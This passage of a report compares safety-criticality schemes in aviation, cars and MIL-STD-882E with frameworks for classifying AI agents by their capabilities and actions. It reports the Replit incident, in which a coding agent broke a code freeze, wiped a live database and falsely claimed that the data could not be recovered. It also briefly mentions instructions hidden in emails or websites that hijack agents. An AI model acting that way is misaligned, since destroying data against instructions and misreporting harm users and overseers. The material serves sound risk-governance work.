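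So a government gains little by inventing a new poison, but it may try to interpret a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement, too broadly. In 2002 Russian forces released an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The member states did not vote until December 2021 to declare that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement under the convention.

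### The technical tests for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these fail to explode until someone disturbs them later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, covers conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Some governments wanted to keep newer shells that release a few guided submunitions. Article 2 excludes a munition of this kind if it passes all five of these tests:

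1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell passes the tests. It releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute and scan the ground for an armoured vehicle. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it carries forty warheads that each weigh less than four kilograms, so it fails the first two tests.

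The drafters could have set a maximum failure rate instead, which would have been closer to the harm they cared about. But failure rates depend on who measures them and where. The makers of the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct device, claimed that fewer than 1% failed. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, put the figure in southern Lebanon at about 10% after the 2006 war. An engineer can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell without knowing how often they fail. However, a manufacturer can design to the thresholds, and a shell with nine submunitions may be no safer than one with ten.

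The third test is also in tension with the ICRC's concern about weapons that select and engage targets. A shell must do something very similar to be exempt from the ban on cluster munitions, and the same feature could bring it under new rules on autonomous weapons. Whether drafters treat a function as making a weapon more or less dangerous depends on which harm they have in mind.

### Functions that arrive in an update

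Software lacks most of the physical evidence that these treaties rely on. A ground crew has to work on a tanker to turn it into a bomber, and a satellite might see them do it. The supplier may need only to add a checkout tool to its server for the office manager's purchasing agent to be able to pay for paper as well as fill a basket, if the agent's permissions allow it. The application can look the same afterward. An administrator could also remove the tool before an inspection and restore it an hour later.

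Watching tests doesn't help much in identifying an AI agent's functions either. An ABM test needed a missile range and a target in the sky, but a developer can test an agent's payment function privately on its own computers. Quantities are also a poor guide, because the same few lines of code can make any number of payments.

Regulators could still use SALT II's rule about types. A regulator who could not see how each customer had configured an agent could treat every copy as able to make payments if any version of the product could. This would unfairly count the agents of customers who had switched payments off, much as the treaty's rule could count short-range cruise missiles as long-range ones.

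The company that runs an agent can check what the agent can do more easily than a Cold War satellite analyst could check a weapon, because it can read the agent's permissions and logs directly. A regulator or customer would need access closer to that of chemical weapons inspectors, as well as evidence that the company is still running the version they examined after they leave.

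## How safety engineers rate the functions of a machine

Engineers who approve an aircraft or a missile can usually study its design, unlike the analysts who checked compliance with SALT II from satellite photographs. But a modern aircraft has too much software to check all of it to the highest standard, and much of it could fail without hurting anyone. Passengers are annoyed if an airliner's reading lights go out, but some of them may die if its wheel brakes fail on landing. Safety engineers therefore rate each function by the harm its failure could cause, and put most of their effort into the functions with the worst ratings.

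The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) reviews civilian safety standards for industrial robots, aircraft and cars, and concludes that standards for human control of weapons should be at least as stringent.

"Critical" has a different meaning in safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure or incorrect operation directly causes a serious accident. An engineer worries about a gun's targeting software because the gun might fire at the wrong ship, and is satisfied once there is enough evidence that it won't. The ICRC considers target selection critical even when the machine does it perfectly, because no person has chosen the target.

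### Functional hazard assessment in aviation

Aircraft makers begin with a functional hazard assessment, often before they have decided how to build each system. They list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the ground, without specifying which parts will do it. Then they consider how each function could fail. It might stop working, work poorly, or start when it shouldn't, with or without a warning to the crew. The engineers work out what each failure would do in each phase of a flight and rate the effect as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or no safety effect. The rating determines how strictly they must develop and check whatever performs the function.

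ARP4761, the industry's guideline for these assessments, uses an airliner's wheel brakes as an example. Its ratings run roughly as follows.

| Failure | Likely effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on landing, without warning | The aircraft runs off the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Brakes fail on landing, but the crew knows beforehand | The crew picks a more suitable airport and prepares the passengers | Hazardous |
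| Brakes fail while taxiing, without warning | The aircraft hits a vehicle or building at low speed | Major |
| Brakes fail while taxiing, but the crew knows | The crew steers clear of obstacles and calls for a tug | No safety effect |

The same function gets four ratings here, depending on when it fails and what the crew knows. Engineers develop the function to the standard that the most severe rating requires.

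For physical parts, regulators attach a probability to each rating. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the ICRC explains to mean that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause one.

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out, which software doesn't. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes errors whenever the inputs trigger it. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for the work done on the software instead of a failure rate. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

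This leaves some room for newer techniques in less critical functions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that a machine-learning system could meet the level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and traditional software development.

### How the car industry combines three scores

Under the ISO 26262 standard, carmakers describe a failure in a particular driving situation and score it for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often a car is in that situation. The method leaves out the chance that the software fails. Controllability is whether the driver, or someone else involved, could still avoid the harm.

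| Score | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No injuries | Almost inconceivable | Controllable in general |
| **1** | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| **2** | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| **3** | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
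| **4** | (not used) | More than 10% of driving time | (not used) |

The three scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO 26262 gives the levels in a table, but adding the scores produces the same result. A total of 10 means level D, which is the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower, or any score is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

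Automatic emergency braking software applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect an obstacle. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. The ICRC notes that self-driving cars have had accidents from both kinds of failure, including one in 2018 that killed a pedestrian whom the system had failed to identify.

Suppose the software brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead and a lorry close behind. The crash could be fatal (3), cars are in this position fairly often (3), and neither driver has much chance of preventing it (3). The total is 9, so the carmaker must develop the function to level C.

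Now suppose the software does nothing when the car in front stops suddenly. The crash could be just as bad (3) and the situation about as common (3), but the brake pedal still works, and nearly all attentive drivers would use it (1). The total is 7, which is level A. Both sets of scores are illustrative, and a real team might well argue about them.

A carmaker can also redesign the function to lower its level. If the software could brake at full force only briefly, crashes caused by false braking might be less serious. A severity score of 2 would lower the function from level C to level B.

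The level then sets the required rigour, such as which testing techniques developers use and what they document. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) identifies the underlying principle that adequate rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This principle is an assumption about software development, and nobody measures the finished program's failure rate to confirm it.

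### Harm and machine control in MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E covers everything the US military buys, from aircraft to buildings. It rates most hazards by combining their severity with their probability. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because most software is written for one application and engineers don't have enough historical data to estimate how often a single function will fail.

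The standard has four bands of severity.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| **Critical** | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| **Marginal** | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
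| **Negligible** | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

These thresholds come from the 2012 text, which also has criteria for environmental damage. Meeting any one criterion is enough, so an accident that costs $10 million and injures nobody is catastrophic. The cost includes repairs, clean-up and expected fines. A military programme can use different thresholds if it gets formal approval.

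The standard then sorts software functions into five control categories.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| **1. Autonomous** | Controls hardware that could cause harm, with no assured way for anyone or anything else to detect a problem and step in |
| **2. Semi-autonomous** | Controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
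| **3. Redundant fault tolerant** | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards against each hazard |
| **4. Influential** | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| **5. No safety impact** | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-related information |

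A matrix combines the severity with the control category to give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Autonomous** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **2. Semi-autonomous** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3. Redundant fault tolerant** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4. Influential** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5. No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

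At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing. If a programme skips work that index 1 requires, its staff must record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

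The index measures how much checking a function needs and, according to the standard, should not be read as a measure of risk. A function at index 1 may be very safe after all that checking.

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), the Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam applied the standard to an imaginary pair of delivery robots that carry hazardous packages and use image recognition to find the recipient. They treated delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic. If a robot decides on its own whom to give the package to, with nothing to stop a mistake, its recognition function is in category 1 and gets index 1. If a person has to confirm the recipient, and independent safeguards cover each way the robot could be wrong, a wrong delivery would be just as harmful, but the software could no longer cause one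 by itself. The function therefore moves to category 3 and gets index 2.

The military standard also covers software that only gives advice, which the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes. If software displays an instruction for an operator to act at once and a mistake could kill someone, it gets index 1, the same as software that acts alone. A person's involvement lowers the category only to the extent that the person, or some other safeguard, could prevent the accident. This is better than excluding all decision-support systems, at least where the concern is accidents.

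MIL-STD-882E ranks the ways engineers can deal with a risk they have found. Designing out the hazard ranks first, and warning devices rank fairly low. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Telling staff to check a machine's work carefully would count as a procedure.

MIL-STD-882E, as amended by Change 1 in September 2023, is still in force. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed that version as the most current in June 2026. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking", as quoted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023). The draft was to include a separate criticality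 matrix and index for AI, but neither was finished.

The Pentagon then set up a working group to reconsider the whole standard. DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The options included revising the standard or replacing it with one from outside government.

### Precedents for AI components and mixed products

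ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that two international standards bodies published in 2024, sorts AI by its role in a safety function. A guard that stops a factory press when someone reaches inside performs one such function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the press |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Runs inside the safety system | Decides from a camera image when to stop the press |
| **B** | Helps engineers develop the safety system, but does not run in it | Drafts some of the guard's code |
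| **C** | Has no part in the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Schedules jobs so tightly that workers reach into the press more often |
| **D** | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because designers have separated the two | Orders spare parts from a separate network |

Levels A and B each have two sublevels, depending on whether the AI can make the function's decisions automatically. At level A, for instance, an AI that only checks the guard for faults is in the milder sublevel.

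TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but other known methods can compensate. For Class III, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. A large language model that decided when to stop the press would probably be in Class III, but the same model could order spare parts at level D without any safety objection. Under the report, engineers can therefore use a model in some roles without having to judge the model itself.

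The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with some products that are only partly medical devices. An app might analyse heart recordings, which the FDA regulates, and also book appointments, which it does not. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, so an app that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions.

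The FDA generally reviews only the regulated function, but it expects the maker to assess whether the others could make that function less safe or effective. The booking feature might use so much of the phone's memory that a warning about the patient's heart arrives late, or it might change a date of birth that the analysis depends on. If so, the maker has to explain how it has dealt with the problem. The guidance encourages makers to keep functions separate in the design, which makes such effects easier to rule out.

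An LLM agent is hard to rate under either scheme because its functions are hardly separate. The office manager's purchasing agent would use the same model, working from the same text, to read a supplier's message and to place an order. The FDA would not need to review the message-reading on its own, but it would have good reason to ask how a misleading message could affect the order.

### What the ratings assume about software and people

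A functional hazard assessment depends on knowing what a function should do and how it can go wrong. In an afternoon, an engineer can list most of the ways brakes can fail. Listing the ways a language model can fail at answering a customer's email is much harder, because the model can write almost anything, and whether a sentence is a mistake often depends on the customer.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) traces the problem to the specification, the statement of what software should do in each situation. Engineers normally verify a program by comparing its behaviour with its specification. Developers of a machine-learning system choose data and a training objective instead of writing a specification, and the system learns its behaviour from those, so engineers have nothing explicit to compare that behaviour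 with.

Testing only partly makes up for this. The Department of Defense (2025), in guidance on testing AI systems, warns that small changes in input can alter a model's behaviour and that developers change the systems quickly. Both make it hard to generalise from particular tests. An agent that handled a thousand invoices correctly last month may mishandle an unusual one today, or the same invoices after an update.

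As a partial remedy, Kroll and Berzins describe setting bounds within which any behaviour would be safe. An agent's tools can provide such bounds. Nobody can specify everything a model might write, but a payment tool can fail in fairly few ways, such as paying the wrong account, paying the wrong amount or paying twice. If the tool refuses any payment above $100, one call can lose at most $100, whatever the model does. But Kroll and Berzins note that the bounds rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. A limit on each payment does little to limit the total loss if the agent can make a thousand payments.

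Function-level ratings therefore seem better suited to what an agent does through its tools than to what it writes. They also treat each function mostly by itself, and critics who prefer STPA object that accidents often come from interactions between functions.

The car industry's controllability score depends on a person who can react. ISO 26262 assumes a qualified driver who is fit to drive and paying attention. In the second braking example, where the software failed to stop the car, the rating was only level A because that driver could brake. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake, so the controllability score rises from 1 to 3 and the same failure is rated level C.

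Office agents often resemble the taxi. According to the ICRC, a supervisor who is to intervene needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to take back control or switch the machine off. A manager who first learns of a payment from the bank statement has none of these. Kroll and Berzins write that even supervisors who are present often miss mistakes, because frequent alarms wear them down or they lose skills they no longer practise. It would therefore be a mistake to rate a function as controllable just because someone is watching, and the military standard's categories could be misused in the same way.

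### Extending the military standard to machine learning

Nagy and Sivapragasam found that the standard's rating step works for machine learning without change. Delivering a dangerous package to the wrong person is equally harmful whether a neural network or a conventional program chose the recipient, and the type of program is not a factor in the matrix.

Engineers must analyse the code of a catastrophic function in category 1 or 2, for example with tests showing that each condition in the program can change the result. This check is difficult for a neural network because most of its behaviour comes from numbers set during training, and engineers can learn little about that behaviour from the surrounding code. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that developers probably could not complete all the work required at index 1. Testing every possible input instead would take too long, even for small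 systems.

They advised lowering the function's rating by reducing the harm it can do or the control it has. Developers should first ask whether conventional code could do the job. If it can't, they should explain in writing why no person or conventional safeguard can check the result.

That advice is sensible but only partly solves the problem. A catastrophic function that moves from category 1 to category 3 no longer needs code analysis, but its index of 2 still requires design analysis, which is also difficult for a neural network. The move is justified only if the safeguards are real and independent. A programme under pressure could add a nominal human check, claim category 3 and do less work on a function that is as dangerous as before.

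In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) proposed a development plan for AI functions. Developers answer questions about where the training data came from, whether the data resembles real conditions, and whether an independent party will review it. The plan draws on a wider set of fourteen tasks that, according to Green, run from requirements to testing. The plan at least gives developers something to do where code analysis fails, but many of the tasks consist of questions for developers to answer, and a well-argued answer about training data is weaker evidence than a test that a program can pass or fail.

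In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) reports that the US Army's aviation and missile safety office is also revising the criteria for severity, software control and rigour. She warns that existing hazard analyses may not suit AI systems whose uses are flexible or uncertain. Her office recommends adding STPA, though she does not consider it a complete solution. Engineers found missing interfaces when they applied STPA to the Army's planned family of new aircraft.

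## Proposals to classify AI agents by what they can do

An AI agent can do harm only if it has the means. If the office manager's purchasing agent has no way to release a payment, it cannot send money to the wrong supplier, even if the model makes a mistake, the manager words her request badly or someone hides an instruction in an email. A company that removes the payment function gets this protection without having to predict how the model will behave, which is a considerable advantage because it is hard to specify what a language model should do.

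Most of what an agent does may also be fairly harmless. Dayos, the software company that sorted its internal IT requests by risk, put 60% of them in the lowest tier, according to IMDA. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent was not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. With a single rating for the whole agent, Dayos would have had to either send every password reset to an engineer or let the agent change security settings.

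Companies already control software by type of action. A bank's systems record which accounts may view a customer's file and which may release a wire transfer. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that categories of action map directly onto these systems, so an examiner can check a bank's description of its agent against the permissions in force. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to sort an agent's actions into three tiers by risk and reversibility, and to enforce the tiers at a gateway before the agent can act.

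Rating functions separately may miss harm that several functions cause together, which a later section discusses. But one function can be enough.

### How a coding agent deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored. Fortune magazine reported the incident that month.

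Most of the agent's other work on the project, such as writing code, could go wrong without lasting damage. The agent did lasting damage because it could change the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits built into the system over instructions to the model. If the agent's credential for the live database had been read-only, the command would have failed even though the model violated the freeze.

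Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This fix reduced what the model's delete command could affect, without changing the model itself. A "high-risk" label on the whole product might have made Lemkin more careful, but he would not have learned from it which permission to remove.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

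Khoo and colleagues cite the Replit case in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, published in December 2025 by GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They wrote the framework for central teams that have to approve many agents and cannot study each one from scratch.

The framework starts with an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and its design, including who has access to what. Every agent has these, so all agents share a set of basic risks. The framework then adds the risks from the agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. It lists thirteen capabilities in three groups.

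| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| **Interaction** | Conversing with people; handling images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet search; operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard; using other software interfaces |
| **Operational** | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

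The groups do not rank the capabilities by danger. Internet search and business transactions are in the same group, although a mistaken search is usually harmless and a mistaken transaction may cost a lot of money.

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for rating capabilities instead of individual tools. First, tools do not match functions one to one, so rules for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date, whereas a company can apply a rule for business transactions to a new payment tool. Second, rating capabilities lets the central team examine some agents closely and pass others quickly. Third, capabilities are easier for ordinary managers to understand. Someone who has never heard of an MCP server can still imagine what might go wrong if software sends official letters.

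The second reason is that systems with more capabilities are, according to Khoo and colleagues, inherently riskier, particularly when those capabilities have a significant impact. The impact of the capabilities matters more than their number, since an agent whose only tool wires money can still do serious harm.

To choose controls for a capability, a team starts with a register of known risks. Each entry describes where the risk comes from, how the failure happens and what harm results. The failure may come from the agent, a malfunctioning tool or an outsider who manipulates the agent. The team scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. If both scores reach the minimum thresholds set by the company, the team adopts or adapts the controls listed for that risk.

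Khoo and colleagues work through this for an imaginary coding agent similar to Replit's. They give "overwriting or deleting database tables or files" an impact of 3, because the agent only puts applications into a test environment, and a likelihood of 4, because Replit's agent had already failed this way. The imaginary company's thresholds are 3 and 3, so it has to act. The register lists these controls for the risk:

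- Keep earlier versions or recoverable copies of stored data.
- Do not give the agent permission to change data unless it strictly needs it.
- Require a person's approval for any destructive change.

The first is a "cardinal" control, which every company must adopt. The other two are "standard" controls, which a company should adopt or adapt. The framework therefore treats being able to undo a deletion as more basic than having a person approve it beforehand. This seems sensible because recoverable copies still help when the approver makes a mistake.

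The problem with these two thresholds is that the company would not have to adopt any controls for a risk with the maximum impact of 5 if its likelihood were only 2, which is below the likelihood threshold. Aviation takes almost the opposite approach, requiring an aircraft maker to show that a catastrophic failure is rare. The maker cannot drop the failure from its list just by judging it to be rare.

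There is not much evidence yet that the framework works. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated it empirically, and both of their worked examples are hypothetical. In one, a research assistant starts with 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. In the other, the coding agent starts with 48 risks, but the register printed with the paper lists only 46, so the examples seem to use a different version. A real case or an academic study supports each risk in the register, which is good evidence that the risks exist but little evidence that the controls reduce them.

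### The Agent Reliability Profile

GovTech's framework helps a company decide which controls to adopt. The Agent Reliability Profile is meant to let outsiders, such as a bank's customers or supervisors, check what an agent can do. Its first author, Mike Hsu, was acting US Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks. He now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. He and his colleagues circulated the proposal as a working draft in September 2026.

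A profile covers one deployed agent, including its model, tools, credentials, settings and accountable owner. Changing any of these can change the risk, so a vendor's assessment of the product is not enough. The profile's central claim is that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, which Hsu and colleagues write as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployed agent. The terms on the right make up four "axes":

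- **Autonomy tier (T).** This runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits and nobody approves its actions at the time.
- **Operational design domain (O).** This is the setting the agent is meant for, including its use case, data, customers and jurisdiction.
- **Action classes (A⁺ and A⁻).** A⁺ is the set of actions the agent may take, and A⁻ is the set it may not.
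- **Control envelope (C).** This covers the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, approval gates and logs.

One of the paper's illustrative profiles describes a coding agent at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. The agent may read code, run tests, draft changes and submit them for review. It may not merge those changes into the main code, deploy them, alter access controls or read passwords. If its credentials would let it merge code, the claim about its actions is false, even if it has never merged anything.

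Because the prohibited actions are listed explicitly, testers can try to provoke them. For example, they can plant an instruction that tells the agent to merge its own code and see whether it tries. A profile also has "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet. An agent that fails a floor gets no profile, even if it completes nearly every task.

The twelve action classes run from actions without side effects to actions that extend the agent's own powers.

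| Class | Example | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| **A1. Read or retrieve** | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
| **A2. Analyse or compute** | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| **A3. Draft for a person** | Draft an email or code | Fully |
| **A4. Recommend or route** | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully |
| **A5. Write internally** | Add a case note | Yes |
| **A6. Submit or commit internally** | Close a case | Partly |
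| **A7. Communicate externally** | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| **A8. Transact within bounds** | Block a card | Partly |
| **A9. Move funds** | Release a wire transfer | No |
| **A10. File with a regulator** | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| **A11. Change access or infrastructure** | Alter permissions | No, and it amplifies risk |
| **A12. Delegate or create agents** | Give credentials to another agent | Amplifies risk |

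None of the classes mentions deleting data. Wiping a live database counts as internal writing, so it would fall in A5 alongside case notes, and the table lists A5 as reversible. But a bank could also argue that wiping a database changes infrastructure, which would put it in A11, so two banks might place the Replit incident six classes apart. Hsu and colleagues expect borderline cases to take up committee time. Each profile has a separate field for whether the agent's actions are reversible, but adding a class for destroying data would be simpler.

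A profile expires after a fixed period, which is one month in both of the paper's examples. It can also become void earlier. These changes would ordinarily void it:

- The agent moves into a new operational design domain.
- It gains a class of action with more serious consequences.
- The company removes a critical control.
- The agent gets new access, or a new owner.
- New connections between agents create new ways to delegate.
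- The model or the software around it changes in a way that could alter the behaviour that testers examined.

This is a reasonable way to handle functions added in an update. The purchasing agent's profile would lapse if the agent gained a checkout tool, but someone would still have to notice the new tool. Hsu and colleagues accept that a profile describes an agent at one moment and that some risk remains between checks.

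The strength of a profile also depends on who has checked it. At Level 1, the company compiles it from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2 the company tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider does. The profile's overall level is the lowest of the levels for its four axes:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

If an outsider verified an agent's control envelope but the company only asserted which actions the agent could take, the whole profile would be at Level 1.

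The Agent Reliability Profile only partly supports function-level classification. Its action classes describe functions, but it gives the deployed agent a single autonomy tier. For an agent like Dayos's, whose autonomy varies with the request, the company would have to choose one tier that doesn't reflect this variation or write more than one profile.

Nobody has reported using the profile in practice. Hsu and colleagues plan a five-phase programme, starting with a test of whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They are right to begin there, because the test needs few resources and an outsider can learn little from a profile if two banks would classify the same action differently.

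### Read-only agents and one-click wire transfers

Hsu and colleagues write that, on the action axis alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Ranking the two by autonomy would reverse the order. If the read-only agent misreads an account, the bank can discard the answer, but the money may be gone if the assistant gets the account number wrong and an employee approves the transfer without looking.

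But the table of action classes makes the comparison less clear. Drafting for a person is A3, which is fully reversible, while moving funds is A9. If the assistant only fills in a form, and the employee's click sends the money through the bank's ordinary payment software, the assistant has done nothing above A3, which is two classes above reading. The gap is large only if the click tells the assistant to release the money, or if the bank counts the payment as part of what the assistant does.

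The ICRC's exclusion of decision-support systems creates a similar boundary. A bank could move its assistant from A9 to A3 by having a different program carry out the last step, even though the user's click would still send the same money to the same account. The action axis would be useful here only if a profile specified which later steps count as the agent's own.

Hsu and colleagues also qualify the claim. They write that the sensitivity of an agent's data, which a profile records under "data authority", can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent. They add in a footnote to the table that its entry for reading excludes leaks and theft caused by weak cybersecurity, which are outside the profile's scope.

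That leaves out the risks of reading data. If an agent reads medical records or account histories, disclosure may be the main harm it can do, and nobody can recall a record once a stranger has copied it. Reading also exposes an agent to hidden instructions. Khoo and colleagues consider a malicious website that hijacks their hypothetical research assistant, and rate this risk 4 out of 5 for impact and 5 out of 5 for likelihood. They rate the coding agent's deletion of data only 3 for impact, but that is because the data is in a test environment.

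The claim still usefully corrects scales that measure only autonomy. It probably holds for an agent that reads public statistics, but the order could easily reverse if the agent reads patients' files.

### Singapore's guidance on high-stakes and irreversible actions

Two frameworks from Singapore deal with actions of this kind as they happen, and neither is legally binding. The first is IMDA's governance framework, now in version 1.5, which IMDA updated on 5 June 2026. The digital ministry's January announcement of the original version, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations.

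IMDA advises companies to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval. It suggests four kinds.

| Reason for approval | Examples |
|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law; anything that may create liability |
| **Irreversibility** | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments |
| **Unusual behaviour** | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice the usual length |
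| **The user's own limits** | Purchases above an amount the user has set |

For high-risk actions, a company can make approvers justify their decisions in writing. IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default if no supervisor is reachable or if the company has no approval policy for it. The Replit agent's deletion would have needed approval under this guidance.

The framework's examples of irreversible actions are very broad. If every outgoing message needed approval, a customer service agent that answers ten thousand emails a day would need ten thousand approvals a day. IMDA says that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. Companies therefore have to decide which irreversible actions are important enough to require approval, and the framework gives only general guidance on how to do so.

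IMDA's case studies describe how two companies decided when an agent needs approval. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lets its coding agent CodeBuddy read files without approval but not edit them. Approval to edit lasts only for the session, while approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, can be permanent for a project or a command. This seems the wrong way round, since one shell command can delete far more than one edit. Tencent partly makes up for it by monitoring commands and asking for approval again when one looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones before.

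Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director chooses which employees' records the agent may use and sets a limit on the total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Nobody has to approve each step, but an error within the limits could still get through.

These cases are evidence that companies can apply function-level controls in real work. But the companies supplied the accounts themselves and report no error rates from before and after they introduced the controls. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, which is a good reason to use an agent but not evidence that its tiers prevent harm.

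The second framework is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

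*MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes how SAFR checks an agent's decisions before they are executed. The agent first states what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system checks the agent's identity against a register and then compares the action with the institution's rules. A component called the disposition engine returns one of four results: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A tamper-evident log records the decision.

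The summary describes no fixed rule for irreversible actions. Each institution writes its own rules, drawing on regulation, company policy and customers' instructions. One bank might let an agent release wires under $500 and escalate larger ones, while another might escalate all wires. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), another law firm's alert, stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. SAFR therefore gives banks a way to enforce a list of critical functions that they have to draw up themselves.

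According to Rajah & Tann Asia, firms have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients. The summary gives no figures for how often the checkpoint stopped a harmful action or delayed a harmless one.

### Four tests for a critical function

The other three schemes give some guidance on which functions are critical, but they use different tests.

| | Khoo and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues | IMDA |
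|---|---|---|---|
| **Irreversibility** | Calls for a person's confirmation | Main basis for ordering the classes | Calls for approval |
| **Legal effect** | Official communication and business transactions are separate capabilities | Regulatory filing has its own class | Possible liability calls for approval |
| **Sensitive data** | Raises the impact score | Recorded in a separate field | Editing it calls for approval |
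| **Growth of the agent's powers** | Delegation and system management are separate capabilities | The two highest classes | Limits on permissions, but not among the suggested checkpoints |
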